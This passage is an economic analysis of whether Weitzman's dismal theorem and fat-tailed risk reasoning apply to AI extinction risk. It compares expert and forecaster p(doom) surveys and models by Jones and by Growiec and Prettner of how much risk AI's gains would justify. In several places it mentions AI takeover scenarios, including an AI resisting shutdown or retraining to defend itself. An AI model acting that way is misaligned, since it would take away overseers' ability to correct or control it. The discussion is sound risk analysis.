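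Graciela Chichilnisky proved that if utility has both a floor and a ceiling, then for any two policies that are not equally good, there is some probability so low that events less likely than that cannot reverse their ranking. At γ = 2 the standard formula already has a ceiling, so adding a floor is enough for her result to apply. There is then always a probability of catastrophe low enough to accept, but how low depends on λ. For example, a policy that costs 1 per cent of consumption and removes a catastrophe is worth its cost only if the chance of the catastrophe is more than about 1 in 100,000 when λ is 1,000, or about 1 in 10,000 when λ is 100.

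### Whose utility has the floor?

Society's total utility may have no floor even if each person's utility has one. Millner constructed a population in which everyone's utility has a floor but people differ in how much they dislike risk. If enough of them are sufficiently risk-averse, total utility goes to minus infinity while consumption is still above zero. He therefore doubted that modest public spending on asteroid defence proves that society puts a modest value on its survival, because the few people who make such decisions may not include those who fear catastrophe most.

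Accounting for population weakens the result. Weitzman's formula measures the welfare of an average person, so a world with one starving survivor is as bad as a world with billions of them. Millner preferred to add up everyone's welfare, measured by how far it exceeds a minimum standard. Fewer people are alive to suffer as consumption falls towards zero. At γ = 2, this makes expected utility finite if population falls faster than consumption.

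Counting lives this way distinguishes extinction from misery. In Weitzman's formula without a floor, the infinity comes from people living on almost nothing. The loss from extinction is all the good lives that people would otherwise have lived. That loss may be enormous, but it is finite unless the number of those lives or the value of each is unlimited.

### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman thought his critics focused too much on the infinity, which he called a "side show" in 2011. He was mainly concerned that the finite number left after removing the infinity depends on details that nobody understands well, such as exactly where to put the floor or cut off the tail.

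Weitzman gave a rough example. American studies valued a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. At that rate, each person should pay about ten years' income to avoid a level of greenhouse gases that carried a 1 in 20 chance of "the death of humanity". The figure should be reduced because the catastrophe would be centuries away, and increased, perhaps considerably, because it would kill everyone. Weitzman admitted that the calculation had many serious flaws, and used it to show how hard it is to find an upper limit.

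Weitzman later conceded more to his critics. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he called the infinite limit "empirically unbelievable" and the theorem, taken literally, "an absurd result". Nobody would pay an infinite amount to keep one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air, so something had to be wrong with the model. The tail might not have the exact shape he assumed, the standard utility formula might fail near zero, or the worst outcomes might be so far in the future that discounting cancels them. He called Millner's assessment fair. He also wrote that he had no good answer to why the probabilities should follow a fat-tailed curve. He could say only that so little is known about extreme damage that economists should be aware of what such a curve would imply.

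With these concessions, Weitzman gave up the unlimited loss that the third step of the five-step argument requires, but he still criticized economists who cut off the tail without defending the choice.

### Which remote possibilities belong in a model?

In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that, despite appearances, Nordhaus and Weitzman mostly agree about how likely a catastrophe is. Both thought that the worst outcomes were very unlikely and that nobody could say how unlikely. Weitzman took this as a reason to include those outcomes in the calculation, while Nordhaus took it as a reason to leave them out, at least in the work of individual economists. Nordhaus believed that panels of experts from several fields could better judge such dangers, and that governments could revise their policies as surprises arrived.

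The dispute is about what to do when the data are insufficient, so more climate data would not settle it. Dethier suggests comparing the policies that follow from each approach. If the policies are much the same, economists should prefer Nordhaus's approach because it is simpler. If they differ, the choice depends partly on ethics and on what is practical.

He also asks economists to treat poorly understood dangers consistently. If they include climate disasters but leave out equally obscure dangers of other kinds, climate policy will look better than it would if they included all of them or none. He gives the example of a "Skynet-style AI", whose tail might be much thicker than the climate's because it is far more speculative. Cutting the risk of a climate catastrophe from 1 per cent to zero is also worth less if civilization is likely to end some other way.

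For AI, consistency means also counting the disasters that might happen if development stops. In 2010, Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as an exotic possibility that should keep economists alert to extreme events. But the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

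### How much insurance a finite loss can justify

Nordhaus used earthquakes to explain how much an extreme tail can matter. Suppose planners prepare for the worst earthquake they expect in a century and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years, and so on. Often the rule barely changes. Under the dismal theorem, the safe distance would grow without limit. In an intermediate case, which he called weak tail dominance, rare earthquakes change the rule a great deal, but the distance eventually levels off. If utility has a floor, the expected loss from a catastrophe must also approach a limit, though possibly a very high one.

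Climate studies mostly point to this middle case. *High Impact, Low Probability* (Dietz, 2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model and found that the estimated losses depended strongly on the tail, but that the weight given to future generations could still matter. Under the dismal theorem, that weight would have been irrelevant. *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributed about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 per cent or less.

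In *Testing the dismal theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) looked for the infinity the theorem predicts in estimates of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of the three models they tested did not support the theorem. The third did when they gave enough weight to the distant future, and previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. Dethier objects that such tests cannot refute Weitzman, because Weitzman was criticizing the assumptions built into those models.

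Weitzman compared protection against the tail to fire insurance. Suppose two equally credible advisers disagree, one telling a homeowner that insurance is unnecessary because few houses burn down and the other recommending full cover. The homeowner should not choose between them at random, because being wrong without insurance is much worse than being wrong with it. Quiggin points out that most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are also less than 5 per cent likely in any year.

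But insurance is worth buying only up to a certain price. A society with a λ of 1,000 should give up 10 per cent of its consumption to remove a 1-in-9,000 chance of its own end, but not a smaller one. With a λ of 100, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 900 to justify the same sacrifice.

These figures support spending far more on AI safety than an ordinary industrial hazard would justify. They could also support a stop, but its advocates have to estimate how much of the danger it would remove and compare that with what people would give up, including the gains from AI. A ceiling on utility can make those gains surprisingly small. Anyone who avoids the comparison by treating λ as infinite also has to accept the bill for deflecting Nordhaus's asteroid, however unlikely an impact is.

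## Is the risk from AI fat-tailed in the way climate risk is?

Whether the dismal theorem applies to a danger depends on how much people have observed of it (n) and how much they could rule out beforehand (k). Weitzman compared climate change with two other dangers on this basis. He thought k was high for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has tested countless combinations of genes over millions of years, and a gene that suits farmers is unlikely to outcompete others in the wild. For large asteroids, n is high, and he put the chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries at roughly 10,000 times the chance of a large impact.

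He listed "runaway computer systems" among other dangers but did not apply the test to them. He allowed that each danger might deserve its own application of the theorem, with a separate estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are. Nobody appears to have published a full application of the theorem to AI.

### What people know about advanced AI

For AI, k looks low, because it is hard to find a general principle that rules out disaster. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström considered one candidate, that a superintelligent system might discover objective moral truths and act on them. He was sceptical, and thought that this possibility would not reduce the risk to zero anyway.

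It is harder to say what n is. Researchers have observed many AI systems, but never one that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Weitzman's model also assumes that the unknown scale s stays the same while people learn about it, and he noted that his conclusion is stronger when the process keeps changing, as AI does with every generation of models. If evidence about AI lost half its relevance with each new generation, researchers could study every generation forever and never have more than twice the evidence that one generation provides.

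People also have a poorer idea of what an AI catastrophe would look like than a climate one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that climate scientists can measure temperatures and sea levels and have established models of how these change, whereas with frontier AI nobody can even list the events that need probabilities. They propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each is. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because some fears look less likely once someone has to write out the steps.

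People seem to know at least as little about AI catastrophes as about climate catastrophes. But ignorance alone does not make a tail fat. Feedbacks help make the climate tail fat, because climate sensitivity is proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks.

AI could have a similar feedback if it speeds up AI research. Suppose each improvement leads to another one g times as large. The total improvement is 1/(1 − g) times the original if g is below 1, and grows without limit if g reaches 1. If people cannot rule out values of g just below 1, the total has a fat tail, because the chance of exceeding a large total falls only by about half when that total doubles.

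However, the theorem requires a fat tail in people's losses, and a fat tail in AI's capabilities does not guarantee one. Once an AI system can kill everyone, making it a thousand times more capable does not let it kill more people. Weitzman's infinity comes from survivors who live on almost nothing, whereas the main fear about AI is that no one would survive. Whether the theorem applies to AI therefore depends on the kind of loss.

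### Damage short of extinction

AI could do great harm without killing everyone, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Insurers often model catastrophes with two random quantities, the number of events in a period and the loss from each event. Carpenter and colleagues adapt this model to AI. In their simplest version, the losses follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, and the chance that an event is at least ten times as bad as the average is about 1 in 22,000. Under a fat-tailed power law with the same average, that chance could easily be 1 in 160. An event at least a hundred times as bad as the average is practically impossible under the exponential distribution, but has about a 1 in 5,000 chance under the same power law.

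There have been too few AI disasters to show whether the risk is fat-tailed, but some forecasts suggest that it is. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament for experts on various dangers and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert saw a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.1 and 0.38 per cent.

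Extinction would kill up to ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe, but these forecasters thought it only four to six times less likely. When losses have no limit, the expected loss is finite only if a tenfold worse outcome is more than ten times less likely. If the forecasters' pattern continued forever, the expected number of deaths would be infinite, but deaths cannot exceed the population. Two pairs of medians are weak evidence about the shape of a probability distribution, but they suggest that, for damage short of extinction, AI risk may well be fat-tailed in the way climate risk is.

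### Extinction

Extinction either happens or does not, so if it has probability q and would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is q × L. Under expected utility, people who are unsure of q should use its average, and how unsure they are makes no difference. Suppose one adviser is certain that the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 per cent. The average is 5 per cent for both, so at λ = 100 both should be willing to pay the same 83 per cent of consumption to remove the danger.

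Because q is a probability and cannot be greater than 1, uncertainty about it cannot by itself make the expected loss infinite. High estimates can still dominate the average. If someone is 90 per cent confident that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent, their average estimate is about 5 per cent. A fat tail dominates a climate calculation in a similar way, but here the expected loss can never exceed the full loss from extinction.

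Weitzman argued that expected utility can explain on its own why people might fear unknown odds much more than known ones, if the possible losses have no upper limit. This explanation doesn't work for a loss of fixed size, so anyone who thinks an uncertain 5 per cent chance of extinction is worse than a known 5 per cent chance needs a separate principle, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

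The value of what extinction would destroy could be very uncertain. If L includes everyone who might otherwise live, it depends on how many people that is, and the distribution of possible numbers may also have a fat tail. But this is uncertainty about the value of the future, so it makes every cause of extinction worse, including those that AI might help to prevent, and makes a good outcome from AI more valuable.

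### Outcomes worse than extinction

Weitzman's floor on consumption, D, limits the loss because people die if their consumption falls that far. An AI system, or a dictator with one, might remove this limit by keeping people alive in conditions worse than death. At γ = 2 and λ = 100, the utility of life at half of D would be about as far below that of extinction as the utility of life today is above it. At a tenth of D, it would be about nine times as far below.

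If the chance of such a state lasting longer than T years is proportional to 1/T, each tenfold increase in T adds the same amount to the expected years of misery, so the total has no limit. Lasting misery is the one kind of AI loss that could restore the unlimited downside in the second and third steps of the five-step argument.

But someone who relies on it needs a reason to think that AI would keep people alive to suffer. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a conflict between people and AI over energy and raw materials, which would give AI more reason to get rid of people than to keep them alive. A dictator would have more obvious reasons to keep them alive, but dictators are possible without frontier AI, so a stop would not remove every such outcome. And if utility has a floor below death, the expected loss is finite again. Without a floor, society would have to give up almost anything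 to avoid the faintest chance of lasting misery, which is the same difficulty that Nordhaus's asteroid example raises.

### When uncertainty makes survival more likely

When people face a danger year after year, being unsure how large it is can make long-run survival more likely. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. The chance of surviving 40 years is 100 per cent in the first case and 45 per cent in the second, for an average of 72 per cent. If people knew that the annual risk was 1 per cent, the chance would be 67 per cent. Over a century, the chance of survival is 57 per cent when the risk is uncertain and 37 per cent when it is known to be 1 per cent a year.

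Survival is evidence of safety. If the annual risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, then 40 years without a catastrophe reduce the probability that it is 2 per cent from 50 to 31 per cent. In the first year, however, the overall risk is 1 per cent, the same as if the annual risk were known to be 1 per cent, so the uncertainty gives no reason to be less careful now.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, applies similar reasoning to a figure from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, which would give humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true figure was at least ten times lower. If yearly rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally credible, the chance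 of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. If the yearly rate were known to be halfway between them, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

The critique also distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from moving to a new level of technology, and may be over once people have made the move. If superintelligence is mainly a step risk, spreading its danger evenly over centuries exaggerates the long-run total. But if each new AI model brings an independent risk, surviving earlier models gives no evidence about the risk from the next one. Forty releases, each equally likely to carry a zero or a 2 per cent risk, leave a 67 per cent chance of survival, the same as if each carried a 1 per cent risk.

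Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that more uncertainty means a higher probability of ruin. This seems to contradict the hazard example, but it concerns a different unknown, the scale of the shocks. Suppose a shock is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and causes ruin if it exceeds 5. The chance of ruin is about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the chance rises to about 2 in 10,000, even though the average standard deviation is still 1.

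This kind of uncertainty matters because it raises the average probability of ruin, whereas the hazard example holds that average fixed. Someone estimating the risk from AI should therefore allow for surprises in q, but should not then count the same uncertainty as an extra reason to stop.

### How likely do people think it is?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey that Leigh cited, which is still the best known. In October 2023, 1,321 of the respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Anyone who considers all the respondents equally credible should use the mean, because expected utility averages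 over possibilities. But the mean gives a lot of weight to the most alarmed respondents, who may not be the best informed.

Other groups gave very different answers to the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, asked an adapted version beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend an evening on AI extinction are probably more worried than most, and the organizers had also added a remark to the question about AI development continuing unimpeded.

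In November 2026, Kauk put the original question to 241 AI models for the paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026). The middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13 per cent at the expensive end. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements, since the models have probably learned from published surveys. Their close agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the surveys themselves.

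The table compares these medians with the tournament's. The last column shows the share of consumption worth paying to remove the danger completely, using the earlier formula and assuming that disempowerment is as bad as extinction.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Share worth paying at λ = 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 28% | Digital Watch |
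| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 75% | Digital Watch |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 83% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI models, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% | 91% | Kauk |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment, adapted wording | 40–60% | 98% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

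Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

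Some researchers think surveys of this kind use the wrong questions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Most (87 per cent) thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks. A researcher could give these answers and still believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction, because they might worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But the answers do show that extinction was not most researchers' main worry in 2024. In a newer survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

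### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate a probability from past cases, and a physicist can derive one from a well-tested theory. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and that record cannot show whether they can tell a 1 per cent chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need firmer grounds than these estimates for restricting what people do, and they prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability is.

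People's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of one in some number, the median was about 750,000 times lower. The respondents were not AI experts, and the question covered extinction from any cause. But when the answer depends this much on the format, the survey is not measuring a settled belief.

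Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Better questions may help a little. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of people, which is easier to define than "disempowerment".

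One reply is that decision-makers have to assume some probability, even if they never state it. At λ = 100, a government that refuses to spend 1 per cent of consumption to remove the risk of extinction is acting as if that risk were less than about 1 in 10,000. It has no better evidence for that figure than Grace and colleagues have for 5 per cent. Weitzman made the same point when he objected to economists who treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

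Doubt about the surveys also lowers q less than one might expect. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the surveys are worthless and the real risk is negligible, but gives a 10 per cent chance that the researchers' median of 5 per cent is right, should use a q of 0.5 per cent, the same 1 in 200 as in Weitzman's example. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the 10 per cent is also invented. That is true, but any number low enough to be reassuring would be invented too.

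Their preference for policies that make sense at any probability works well for precautions that require little sacrifice. It does not help with a stop, which would sacrifice far too much if the danger is negligible but would be well worth it if the danger is 10 per cent. A government that refuses to estimate q cannot tell which is the case.

The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason to think q is low. He observes that people find AI too valuable to slow down. As he understands the usual account, a superintelligent system would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence. He argues that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable, so the system would have no need to kill them. The danger would arise only if AI stopped being economically useful. Gans adds that people are likely to misuse AI before any such system exists, and he would give that problem more attention.

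Gans's argument deals with only one motive for an AI takeover, self-defence. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a conflict between the AI's objectives and people's, for instance over energy or computing power, is enough for a takeover, even without hostility. In such a conflict, it matters how useful people are to the AI, but Gans's premise is about how useful the AI is to people. People may also value AI in general but still shut down or retrain a particular system, which might then have a reason to defend itself.

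Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the more basic danger is the power superintelligence would give anyone, including the power to make new weapons. If he is right, Gans's argument lowers the probability of one route to catastrophe but not of the others.

None of these arguments shows whether the risk is 0.4 or 10 per cent, but at λ = 100 either figure would justify a large sacrifice to remove the risk, even without a fat tail. If the risk is one in a million, the share worth paying falls to 0.01 per cent, and a fat tail cannot raise it because the loss from extinction is fixed. Setting aside outcomes worse than death, the argument for stopping AI depends much more on the claim that the probability is not tiny than on the dismal theorem.

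## How much risk of extinction would the gains from AI justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses two models to weigh the loss from extinction against the benefits people would give up by stopping AI. In both, he optimistically assumes that AI, if it does not kill everyone, raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

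In the first model, a planner decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good. Each year raises consumption by a share g and carries a hazard rate of δ for extinction. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life to people with consumption c, in multiples of their yearly consumption. One more year of AI then gains them g and costs them δ × v(c). The planner should keep going while the gain is larger, and switch the AI off when

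v(c) = g/δ.

In this simplified model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so population size and the discount rate affect both sides equally and cancel out.

Jones put v at about 6 for Americans today. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years a typical adult has left, and dividing that by average consumption of about $40,000 a year gives roughly 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption. Growth therefore makes the AI less worth its risk, and γ determines how quickly.

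Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year, so the planner stops when v reaches 10. At γ = 1, v rises by only 1 each time consumption multiplies by 2.7, so reaching 10 takes 40 years of growth, with a total extinction risk of one in three. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

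At a hazard of 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones said both hazards were "completely made up", and a planner with γ = 1 who cannot tell whether the hazard is 1 or 2 per cent does not know whether to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction or no risk.

Under the rule, richer people also accept less risk. At γ = 2, people who consume half the American average have a v of 2.5 and would start the AI at any hazard below 4 per cent a year. People who consume twice the average have a v of 13 and would refuse at any hazard above 0.8 per cent a year.

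In Jones's model, the economy doesn't grow once the AI is off. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* assumes growth of 2 per cent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. At a hazard of 1 per cent and γ just above 1, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. At γ = 2 or 3, the planner never runs it. Growth without AI matters much less if growth with AI is 30 per cent a year.

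Houlden also let the planner pause for six months first, and assumed that this would cut the hazard by 5 or 10 per cent of its level. With AI growth of 30 per cent, the pause was worthwhile only at low γ, and only if the planner gave the future a lot of weight or the hazard fell by the full 10 per cent. At higher γ, the planner would run the AI for just a few years, so a slightly lower hazard saves little, while the pause still delays the growth. In the best case the pause raised the value of the future by 3.3 per cent. (Houlden later found an error in a related calculation of the ideal length of a pause, and the corrected code favours some pauses that the original missed.)

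### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, people choose once whether to use AI for ever or never use it. If they use it, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest such probability at which using AI is still better than not using it.

When γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c. Jones assumed that 1 per cent of people die each year and that the planner discounts the future by a further 1 per cent, for a total of 2 per cent. If people had infinite consumption from today, their future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. With ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, it is worth 350 − 1/0.04, or 325. With AI growth of 10 per cent, it is worth 350 − 1/0.12, or 341.7. The planner should therefore accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

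The table gives the cutoffs for this case and others. In the last two columns, AI also halves mortality.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly bad is just above the risk that the gains from AI would justify at γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is below the justifiable risk in every case in the table.

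### A ceiling on what wealth can add

At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10 per cent growth, because utility can never exceed 7 and people are already at 6. In the standard formula, utility has an upper bound only if γ is above 1 and a lower bound only if γ is below 1. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility of living, so that life is better than death and extinction is a finite loss.

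If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is infinitely good and Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. This is the dismal theorem in reverse, with an unlimited benefit in place of the unlimited loss, and it has the same weakness. The infinity comes from levels of consumption that nobody has experienced and that the formula was never fitted to. Jones found the result "unappealing" and preferred a γ above 1.

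A floor under utility makes the possible loss from developing AI finite, and a ceiling does the same for the loss from stopping. Someone who accepts only the floor would have to support developing AI at almost any risk. With both, the fourth step of the five-step argument fails, because a finite benefit can outweigh a finite loss, and whether it does depends on the numbers.

Some evidence suggests that γ is too low for a ceiling. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at how the value of life changes with income. In models like Jones's, a 1 per cent rise in people's consumption should raise the value they put on their lives by γ + 1/v per cent. Studies find a rise of about 0.5 to 1 per cent. If v is 6, that puts γ between 0.3 and 0.8.

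*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that at γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for permanent growth of 10 per cent. But the studies compare people whose incomes differ by a limited amount, so they cannot show how much better life would be for someone a billion times richer. Utility could follow a low γ at today's incomes and still level off at much higher ones. Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1, which they take from research on individual risk aversion. They also warn that a number describing how people spread their consumption over time may not be the right measure of how much extinction risk humanity should take.

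According to Houlden, the economist Philip Trammell raises a different doubt, about whether the ceiling is fixed. A person with unlimited wealth today can probably live a better life than one with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including effective medicines. The ceiling may therefore rise as people invent new products. If AI speeds up invention, a model with a fixed ceiling understates its benefits.

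### What is a year of life worth?

At γ = 2, Jones and Weitzman use the same utility function. Weitzman's can be written as 1 + λ − 1/C, so its ceiling is 1 + λ. Jones's is 7 − 1/C, which corresponds to λ = 6.

This λ of 6 compares a year of life with a year's consumption, whereas the λ of 100 that Weitzman gave for an individual life compares a whole life with one year's consumption. The higher figure suits a sacrifice that people make for a single year, and the lower one suits a sacrifice that they repeat every year. With λ = 6, Weitzman's payment formula, qλ/(1 + qλ), implies that people should give up 37.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and 5.7 per cent to remove a 1 per cent risk.

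A λ of 6 may still be too low. In this function, life on 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption is no better than death. With a λ of 6, that is about $5,700 a year for Jones's average American, but billions of people live on less and still prefer life to death. If the break-even point were $1,000 a year, λ would be 39, and the cutoff for 10 per cent growth would drop from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent.

The same assumption explains most of the gap between Jones's cutoffs and those in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and AI growth of 30 per cent a year, Growiec and Prettner calculate a cutoff of 0.28 per cent, or about 1 in 360. (One sentence of their paper has 0.0028 per cent, or 1 in 36,000, but this is a misprint. Their table gives the probability as 0.0028.)

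Growiec and Prettner assume that death is as good as life at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, subsistence would be about $1.20 a year. This gap makes a year of life enormously valuable in their model, especially at high γ. The last column of the table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of 6 for a year of life.

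| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At γ = 1, the two approaches roughly agree. At γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's inputs imply that an American with 40 years to live would value those years at nearly $700 million, about 70 times the figure US agencies use. One could defend a higher value by arguing that civilization is worth more than the people now alive. Weitzman's example uses 1,000 for civilization and 100 for an individual. The same tenfold increase would raise the 6 to 60 and put the cutoff at 2 per cent when γ = 1.5, which is strict but still seven times as high as Growiec and Prettner's.

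Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction, for example because an AI system has good goals at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change. With the same inputs, their planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction, provided that this took at least 196 years. This follows almost directly from discounting. At 3 per cent a year, everything after the first 196 years makes up 0.28 per cent of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of losing everything now. With Jones's value of life, the planner would accept certain extinction if it were at least 63 years away. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust the discount rate.

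If the danger instead keeps growing with consumption, Growiec and Prettner's planner would almost never choose AI at γ = 1.5. Jones's second model excludes this possibility by assuming that people who survive the first moment are safe from AI forever.

### Paying 87.5 per cent

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, if AI were coming anyway, people would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, assuming γ = 1. They call this figure conservative because people would pay even more at a higher γ.

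Giving up seven-eighths of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption grows by 30 per cent a year. The sacrifice puts people about seven years behind, and after seven years they are richer than they are today. With no growth, the same preferences would justify giving up 66 per cent, or 45 per cent if a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption.

They argue that even a sceptic such as Yann LeCun should want to spend at least 10 per cent of consumption every year on making AI safe. This seems too strong. To match LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent, they combine 1 per cent chances that AI has or develops the wrong goals with a 1 per cent chance that it takes over at all. But they calculate the payment assuming that the takeover has happened, so the 10 per cent is what LeCun should pay in a situation that, on their own reading, he thinks will almost certainly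 never occur.

### Longer lives and future people

In Jones's second model, halving mortality raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because people near the ceiling gain little from more consumption but a great deal from more years of life. Halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26 per cent.

But this means doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If AI lengthened lives by a tenth, the cutoff with 10 per cent growth would be about 9 per cent. Jones's case for a high cutoff therefore depends on medical progress far beyond anything people have achieved, and on that progress being impossible without the AI that carries the risk.

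It also depends on treating extinction as nothing more than many deaths. Jones points out that his planner treats a certainty that 10 per cent of people die as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone does. Many people would think the second much worse. One reason, given in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but they cannot make up for extinction this way. If extinction were twice as bad as the losses Jones counts, all of his cutoffs would halve.

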